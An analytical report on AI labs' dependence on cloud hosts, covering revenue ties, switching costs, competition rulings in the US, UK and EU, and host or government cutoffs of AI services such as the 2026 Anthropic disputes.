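Microsoft's current revenue shows a stronger dependence on OpenAI. Their agreements brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion. The article estimates Microsoft's total AI revenue at about $34 billion, which would make OpenAI's share about 70%. That share is rough because the $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft may not count as AI revenue.

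Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the September quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Losing OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft even if Azure's other customers kept growing.

This gives the labs some bargaining power, but how much they have depends on the supply of compute. While compute is scarce, a cloud company can rent a lab's capacity to someone else, so it has little reason to offer easier terms. In a glut it couldn't easily replace the lab, and might accept lower payments if the lab would otherwise default.

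The large cloud providers are also spreading their risks. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. Amazon owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

New suppliers can be far more exposed to a single customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Nscale therefore has a strong reason not to mistreat Anthropic, but it also has to grow enormously to deliver what it has sold.

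### Using several clouds

A business can reduce its dependence on one host by buying the same model from two. Suppose each host is unavailable 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. In practice the risk is higher, because a faulty update from the lab could affect both hosts at once. The business still depends on the lab for the model and its price.

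OpenAI's April agreement makes it easier for GPT customers to split their work between clouds, and Claude is already available through several. But a customer that splits its work may miss a volume discount or fail to reach a minimum it has promised one cloud, and its engineers have to maintain two sets of log-ins, security settings and monitoring tools.

Neoclouds suit customers who want to run models themselves. The $16 million per megawatt in the Nscale and Lambda deals is roughly $7 an hour per Vera Rubin GPU, if a gigawatt holds as many racks as Bernstein assumes. Smaller customers will probably pay more. Neocloud customers avoid the hyperscalers' bundles of other services, but most of the chips still come from Nvidia, and customers have to keep them in use.

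Neoclouds also rent some of their capacity to hyperscalers. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late, as Sean reports. A customer that uses both Azure and a neocloud that supplies Microsoft may be less protected from delays than it thinks.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give customers the most freedom, because they can change hosts without asking the developer and keep using a version after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that more companies are becoming interested in open models, according to 陆.

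Open-weight models are good enough for a lot of work but still trail the best closed ones. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

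Which model is cheaper depends on how much it costs to fix a mistake. Suppose Opus costs $10 per task and Ergo costs $1. Opus fails on 15 tasks in 100 and Ergo on 35. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $900 but leaves 20 more failures to fix. Ergo is cheaper overall if each failure costs less than $45 to fix.

A customer who can detect failures automatically can do better by trying Ergo first and sending only the failed tasks to Opus. The average cost is then $1 plus 35% of $10, or $4.50, and the success rate is at least as high as with Opus alone. This works well for code that comes with tests, but it is much harder for a legal summary, where a person may have to read the whole document to find the mistake.

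The models' size limits who can host them. Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for users' caches. Most businesses will pay a host by the token instead. They can still switch hosts, but they depend on the developer for a better version, and the developer may decide not to release the next one.

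### What it costs to move an application

Moving an application to another host of the same model can be fairly simple. Engineers change the address the software sends requests to, set up log-ins and billing, and check speed and quality. Moving to a different model takes longer, because prompts that work well on one may work badly on another.

Testing is a large part of the work. Suppose an application gets 90% of its tasks right and the company wants to notice if a new model gets only 88%. A standard statistical test needs about 3,800 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a person takes five minutes to check each answer, checking both models takes about 630 hours. Automatic tests, or comparing both models on the same tasks, can reduce this time considerably.

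The next table uses invented but plausible prices to show when a move saves more than it costs. In this example, the new model is 40% cheaper, two engineers work on the change for three months, and the company runs both versions for one month.

| | Large application | Small application |
|---|---|---|
| Present monthly bill | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Monthly saving | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Engineers | $90,000 | $90,000 |
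| Checking answers | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Running the new version alongside | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Total cost of moving | $152,000 | $125,000 |
| Time to recover it | About 8 months | More than 5 years |

Moving the small application costs almost as much as moving the large one, so its owner has little reason to do it. Even eight months is a long time to recover the cost of a move, because the leading models change every few months and an even cheaper one may appear before then. Portability rules can reduce the charge for moving data, but they don't reduce the testing that a move requires.

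Agents that keep their memory on a cloud company's systems could make it harder for customers to switch clouds. With an ordinary stateless interface, the model keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software sends all the context every time and can send it to another host instead. By contrast, the service that OpenAI and Amazon are developing for Bedrock retains context from earlier work and connects to the customer's tools, data and user identities. OpenAI says the service will run best on AWS's infrastructure.

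Amazon's agent service saves developers a lot of work, but a customer who leaves may have to export the agents' memory, rebuild their connections and test them again. Keeping a separate copy of the memory in a standard format would make a later move cheaper, but the customer would then have to build and maintain part of what it pays Amazon to provide.

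## What have competition authorities found, and what have they ordered?

Competition authorities have found that Amazon and Microsoft have strong market power in cloud computing, and they have raised concerns about the contracts between cloud companies and AI labs. Their remedies so far mainly help ordinary customers move between clouds. No authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to have ordered a cloud company to change how it divides compute among labs or the conditions it attaches to its investments in them.

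### The American study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns.

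The table shows the amounts that were already public.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the lab | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, matching Amazon's first $4 billion of investment in Anthropic. The FTC staff call this circular spending. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. Internal documents also show that a cloud company saw little risk in building capacity for its partner lab, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

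These sums are now out of date. Anthropic initially promised Amazon an average of $0.8 billion a year, and its current commitment averages $11 billion a year. The contract terms in the study are more useful than the sums.

At least one contract had a parity clause. The lab couldn't release a model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and it couldn't keep substantially better models for its direct customers. Labs avoid marketplace fees when customers buy from them directly, and this clause removes the best reason for customers to do so.

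The study also shows how much cloud companies learn about labs. One saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Some partners also exchanged engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The labs had agreed to share much of this, so it isn't evidence of misuse, but it lends credibility to Anthropic's warning that suppliers could use what they learn to compete with it.

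The staff were concerned that partnerships might harm competition in three ways, by leaving other developers short of compute, making it harder for labs to change clouds, and giving the cloud companies information that their competitors lack. The evidence for the first is a 2023 document in which a cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods. OpenAI's move to Azure is relevant to the second. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

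Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but called its section on possible harms speculation (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. He also warned that heavy regulation could strangle AI "in its cradle", although he wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies didn't control AI labs to blunt competition from them.

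Ferguson was right that the evidence was limited. The staff didn't collect evidence from other labs or clouds, and they wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the study's scope. These limits also mean that the study doesn't clear the companies. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argues that the FTC found nothing disturbing, but the staff never set out to decide whether anyone had broken the law.

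### What followed in the United States

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the study came out. The press had already reported a separate FTC antitrust inquiry into Microsoft's cloud business, software licences and AI. That inquiry doesn't appear to have led to any public order. In October 2026, US technology managers were still asking regulators to step in, according to a survey reported in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026). Many said they chose Azure mainly to avoid the extra cost of using Microsoft's software elsewhere.

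The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up a partnership. In November 2024, in its Google Search case, it asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the request in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future investments instead.

### Why merger reviews ended without action

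Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five AI deals to see whether they counted as mergers. A deal can count as a merger in Britain if one company gains "material influence" over another, which requires much less than a majority of the shares. The companies must also be large enough in the UK.

| Deal | Decision | Why the CMA did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
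| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained influence in 2019 but had not since gained control |

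The CMA found a merger only in the Inflection case, so it never considered whether the other four deals harmed competition. Anthropic could hardly have met the size test, which required UK sales of more than £70 million, since its worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million. The European Commission also looked at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

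Merger law fits these partnerships poorly because it depends on who controls a company, while the cloud companies' bargaining power comes mainly from compute contracts and funding conditions. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review deals by some very large companies even if the other company's UK sales are small, but it would still have to find that the large company has material influence over the other.

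### The British cloud investigation

The CMA also spent nearly two years investigating cloud services as a whole. In its final decision in July 2025, it found that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power, according to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Each had up to 40% of UK customers' spending, and Google was a much smaller third. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Amazon and Microsoft had also earned more than their cost of capital for a sustained period, which competition would normally prevent.

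The CMA blamed this partly on charges for moving data out of a cloud and on technical differences that make it hard to use two clouds together. It also criticised Microsoft's software licences, under which Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some business software than it charged Azure customers. This made that software more expensive to run on competitors' clouds. Microsoft and Amazon rejected the findings, as IT Pro's *Misses the mark* reported.

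The investigation ended with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page. Parliament created this status in 2024 to let the CMA set binding rules for a company with entrenched power in a digital market. A company can receive it without having done anything wrong.

In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to start those cloud investigations and accepted voluntary changes instead. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to:

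- let UK customers move their data out free of charge for at least 180 days when they switch, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft;
- charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together;
- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's;
- give competitors a clear way to ask for technical information and features.

Critics doubted that this would be enough. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and asked whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. The head of Civo, a British cloud company, said that voluntary arrangements would "not provide real impact", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The promises on data charges are firmer than he suggests, because both companies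 agreed to write them into customers' contracts, although the technical promises are easier to delay.

The CMA said in October that the companies could do more, and in November it asked developers about two common obstacles to using several clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One is the system that controls who may use what on each cloud, and the other is Kubernetes, a program for running applications across many machines.

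Microsoft faces a formal investigation into its business software, including Windows and Office. In October 2026, the CMA proposed giving it strategic market status in that area. The deadline for a decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). Later measures could cover cloud licences, AI features and connections with competitors' products, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

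This case matters for AI because Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into software that most British businesses already use, and the CMA wants customers to be able to combine that software with other companies' AI tools. A rule requiring this would help OpenAI and Anthropic reach office workers, but it wouldn't help them get accelerators. None of the three problems in the 2025 cloud decision concerned accelerators either.

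### Why the EU made AWS and Azure gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), making them the first cloud services to come under the EU's law for large digital platforms. The Act sets special duties for companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers.

A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing three numerical tests (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). It must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must have maintained those user numbers for three years.

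Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough, but their cloud services didn't meet the user thresholds. Cloud companies sell mostly to businesses under contract, which makes it hard to count individual users. If five million people use a bank's app that runs on AWS, it isn't obvious whether they are AWS's users or only the bank's.

The Act also lets the Commission investigate and designate a company that falls below the thresholds. In such cases, the Commission considers the company's size, the benefits it gets from its data and number of users, how hard it is for customers to leave, and whether it owns several layers of supply. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025 and reached a preliminary view in June 2026.

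The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the main reasons for the decision. AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses depend on them to reach consumers, and their proprietary technology makes switching difficult. The Commission adds that large investments in AI services reinforce these positions, but it didn't announce any findings about how the two companies treat AI labs.

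Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until June 2027, to comply. Kirkwood identifies two duties that apply directly to cloud services. Article 6(6) bars gatekeepers from restricting users' ability to switch between applications and services they access through the gatekeeper's platform. AWS might break this rule if it made a competitor's database or AI model needlessly difficult to use on its cloud. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to let users move their data continuously and in real time. If that data includes the memory that AI agents build up on a cloud company's systems, the rule could make agents much easier to move.

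Both articles protect "end users", a term that fits cloud services awkwardly. Under the Act, a retailer is an end user when it runs its payroll on AWS but a business user when it runs its online shop there, and different data rules apply. Kirkwood finds that the drafters wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud computing in mind. The Commission's third investigation, which is still open, is examining whether the Act suits cloud services and could lead to new duties.

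The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. Amazon's revenue is about $730 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $73 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. The first two under the Act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft complains the Commission left out Google Cloud. AWS had argued in June that designation could discourage investment and innovation in Europe, according to a headline cited in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026).

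Microsoft's complaint is fair as far as AI is concerned, because Google has its own frontier lab and so has the strongest reason of the three to hold back a competing one. Google's smaller share of the general cloud market is still a reasonable ground for leaving it out of a decision about cloud services.

### The EU's switching rules

Google Cloud does come under the Data Act, a separate EU law that has applied to cloud companies of every size since September 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. They then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible.

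Providers can currently charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they must not charge for switching at all. They can still charge a customer who uses two clouds side by side for moving data between them, up to the provider's cost. The law also requires providers to let customers export their data and, for many services, to offer open interfaces.

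This removes a cost, but that cost is often small compared with the engineering and testing a move requires. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) likewise calls moving the application "still the hard part".

The Data Act helps a frontier lab even less. Its definition of switching charges excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a lab could move its data out free of charge and still owe the rest of its minimum payments. Several of the rules also exempt services that a provider has mostly custom-built for one customer, which may include a data centre of accelerators built for a single lab.

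### Which kinds of power do these measures reach?

The next table compares the measures with the main ways a host can gain power over labs and customers. The DMA column is a forecast, because the duties don't apply to AWS and Azure until June 2027 and the courts have yet to interpret them for cloud services.

| Source of power | EU Data Act | DMA | UK measures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for moving data | Banned for switching from January 2027 | Free data portability | Voluntary cuts |
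| Technical obstacles to leaving | Partly | Partly | Voluntary steps |
| Use of a lab's business data | No | Probably | No |
| Favouring the host's own models | No | Unclear | Possible for Microsoft's software |
| Marketplace fees | No | No | No |
| Minimum payments | No | Probably not | No |
| Allocation of scarce compute | No | No | No |
| Conditions on investments | No | No | No |

The DMA's most useful rule for labs may be Article 6(2), which has had little attention in the debate about cloud services. It bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that business users generate on its platform to compete with them. A lab that serves its users from AWS seems to fit the Act's definition of a business user. If so, Amazon couldn't use non-public data on Anthropic's Bedrock sales to set prices for its own Nova models. It is less clear whether the rule covers information that a lab shares under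 an investment agreement, as labs did with much of the information in the FTC's study.

The DMA's rule on fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services. The DMA also bans companies from favouring their own products in rankings, but its definition of ranking doesn't mention cloud services. The Commission might argue that a marketplace such as Bedrock is a different kind of platform, but it would probably have to designate the marketplace separately.

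These gaps matter most during a compute shortage. The authorities have concentrated on making it easier to leave a host, and a business with a modest application benefits from free data transfers and better technical standards. A growing lab's main difficulty is getting enough capacity. If it needs another gigawatt, it has to persuade one of a few suppliers to provide it, and no rule in the table affects who gets that capacity or at what price.

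### Stronger rules and the case for restraint

One stronger proposal is a duty of non-discrimination, which would require a host to offer competing labs the same terms as its own lab. Regulators have long applied such rules to telephone networks. They can test for a margin squeeze by asking whether the host's own lab would make a profit if it paid what rivals pay. The host in the earlier example, which cut its own model's price to $45, would fail this test because its lab would lose $2.20 on every sale.

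Equal treatment is harder to define when capacity is scarce. Suppose a host has 100 megawatts free, its own lab asks for 150 and a rival asks for 50. Sharing in proportion to the requests gives the lab 75 and the rival 25. But if the rival exaggerates and asks for 150, it gets 50. The regulator would have to judge how much each lab needs, or make the host auction the capacity, which favours the lab with the most money. It would also have to compare different chips and delivery dates. A duty covering only marketplace fees and placement would be much easier to enforce.

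Structural separation would go further by barring cloud companies from owning labs or holding large stakes in them, so the host would have no model of its own to favour. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, has argued for separating cloud businesses from their parent companies. Its European branch welcomed the gatekeeper decision in *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*.

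Separation has large drawbacks, though. Google would lose some of the savings it gets from designing its chips and models together. Labs would lose investors who also understand the hardware they use, which would hurt small labs most. An independent AWS would still be one of a few companies with gigawatts of computing capacity to rent. It could charge the same fees and demand the same minimum payments, because its power over labs comes from the shortage of alternatives.

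The case for restraint is that some of these ties have loosened without an order from regulators. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, Anthropic buys compute from several competing suppliers, and more developers have entered the market since the FTC began its study. Rules written for the partnerships of 2024 would already look dated. A badly designed rule could also make cloud companies less willing to build data centres, which would hurt labs more than high fees do.

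But Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 amid antitrust scrutiny, and investigations may have influenced later loosening too. OpenAI and Anthropic could also negotiate their way out of restrictions because every cloud company wanted their business. Smaller labs lack that advantage and are the most likely to accept a parity clause or an exclusive contract in return for compute.

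The evidence is strongest for limiting how hosts use labs' confidential information. The FTC found that detailed information was passing to companies that build competing models, and a host could keep this information from its own model teams without building fewer data centres or selling any shares. The evidence for breaking up the companies is much weaker, because no authority has yet shown that a host used its control over compute to hold back a competing lab.

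## When have hosts cut customers off, and when can governments order it?

Hosts can usually suspend a customer at once if they decide it has broken their terms. Governments need a legal basis to order a cutoff, and courts can overrule them. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two models and tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government also began requiring licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

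### Parler and the Israeli military

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. Over the previous weeks, AWS had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, which AWS's acceptable use policy banned. AWS judged that Parler couldn't reliably remove such posts.

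Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract also let AWS act immediately in some cases, and Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler returned after about five weeks offline, using a smaller host, SkySilk.

In its best-known withdrawal, Microsoft cut off only some of a customer's services. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the storage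 and AI services involved. It told the Israeli defence ministry first and kept its other contracts with the ministry.

The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article and planned to use AWS. Microsoft may therefore have changed where the recordings were stored without stopping the surveillance.

### Losing access to an AI model

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, without warning. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic vaguely cited a breach of its usage policy and that Belo could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts. The suspension was a mistake by automated safeguards, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Belo could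 have bought access to another model the same day, but its staff had lost access to data and working processes they kept in Claude.

A government order caused a much larger withdrawal in June. Three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering that model and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

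The law firm Steptoe found it strange that Anthropic shut out Americans too. Anthropic probably couldn't tell Americans from foreigners quickly enough, because a business account shows who pays but not the nationality of every employee who uses it.

Customers got no notice and had to switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Buying Claude through two clouds would not have helped, because Anthropic had withdrawn the models themselves. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to find every program that might call the suspended models, reroute its requests and record what they had done.

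The shutdown was brief but may do lasting harm. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an unnamed legal expert warned that labs might become less willing to let the government test their models. The article also describes a gap in the rules on how labs should have models vetted. Customers therefore had no clear way to check in advance whether a new model was safe to depend on.

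### The "supply chain risk" orders

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree.

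Anthropic refused, and the government issued four orders. The table draws on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and on *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court.

| Order | What it demanded | Result in court |
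|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, some within six months | Unlawful |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors, suppliers and partners end all business with Anthropic | Unlawful |
| Designation under a 2010 defence law, 3 March | No Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law, 3 March | No Anthropic products in purchases covered by that law | Upheld, 2–1 |

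Hegseth's post was the greatest threat to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the US military. Read literally, the post would have stopped them from selling Claude and from renting accelerators to Anthropic, which gets most of its compute from them. A government could close a lab by threatening its hosts' other business.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon took a narrower view. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay in its products for everyone except the Department of War, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google and Amazon also kept selling Claude for non-defence work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), took the same position in *Where things stand with the Department of War*,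 arguing that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Civilian agencies quickly complied with the president's post. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. The company told the court that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

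### Two courts, two answers

The California court suspended the first three orders on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an adversary. It doesn't let the department ban a company from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

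The evidence about the government's motive was strong. Days before the orders, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, senior official Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The government had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic couldn't, because it hands each model over to the department or a contractor and cannot access, change or shut down that copy. Fable 5's ordinary customers did not have this protection.

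The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the fourth order on 25 September. The 2018 law covers, among other things, acts that "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent, but the majority held that only the company's conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA warns that the majority's reading could allow openly agreed licence terms to be treated as a security risk.

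The majority's view makes some practical sense, because a commander whose software won't work has the same problem whether the supplier is a spy or a company acting on principle. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the department can't accept such uncertainty from a supplier it depends on.

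That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to stop Amazon or Google from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The full court has overturned rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The fourth order stands until the full court acts.

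### Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to close this gap, and the rule took effect on the 19th.

Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same applies to data centres that serve companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

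"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which need roughly a megawatt of power. OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly 2,000 times that.

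A chip seller has to consider whom the buyer's data centre will serve. The data centre's operator has to know where each customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and add up the computing power it provides to that customer across linked sites. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s at each of two linked data centres to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese lab. Each site is below the threshold, but the two together exceed it, and the subsidiary is treated as a Chinese customer because its parent is headquartered in China.

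Operators also have to keep checking, because the rule covers later changes in how they use the chips. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Amazon may therefore find it easier than a local cloud company to expand in Malaysia, which would strengthen the hyperscalers.

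Chinese labs could lose a lot if they can no longer rent advanced chips abroad, since Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. They would have less compute for training and for serving customers, and would probably release new models more slowly. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the US can grant licences and Chinese labs can use more domestic chips. Enforcement will be difficult if customers use intermediaries to hide who owns them.

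### Should hosts be able to refuse?

The Parler and Belo cases show how much discretion hosts have. In both, the host wrote the rules, decided that the customer had broken them and carried out the penalty. Constitutional due process restrains governments but not private companies, so Anthropic could ask a court to overturn a government punishment imposed without a hearing, while Parler had to rely mainly on its contract.

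But hosts need to be able to refuse harmful uses. If a host had to give 30 days' notice before cutting off a customer running a fraud, it would be helping the fraud for another month. If the law required cloud companies to serve every paying customer, Microsoft might have had to keep storing the recordings of Palestinians' calls. Anthropic's limits on military use depend on the same freedom to refuse.

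Wrongful suspensions are a good reason to require a proper appeal. Suppose a host has a million business accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. If its automated system catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it suspends 950 accounts correctly and 999 by mistake. The host could still act at once in dangerous cases, but it would have to give a specific reason, have a person review the decision within a day or two and let the customer retrieve its data. Belo would have been much better off under such a rule, and a real fraudster would have gained little from it.

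### Why other countries want their own capacity

A European customer can lose a service over a dispute it has no part or say in, because American companies have to obey American government orders even when their servers are in Frankfurt. The June shutdown brought fears of a US "kill switch" to that month's G7 summit, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) links the shutdown to Europe's growing interest in AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems it relies on.

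The US government rejects this description, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back on talk of a kill switch, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The United States also has a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since each one makes American products harder to sell, but that gives foreign customers no legal protection.

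How much a country gains from domestic capacity depends on what it runs there.

| Arrangement in Europe | What a US order could still stop |
|---|---|
| American cloud company, American model | The hosting and the model |
| European cloud company, closed American model | The model |
| European cloud company, downloaded open-weight model | Deliveries of new American chips |

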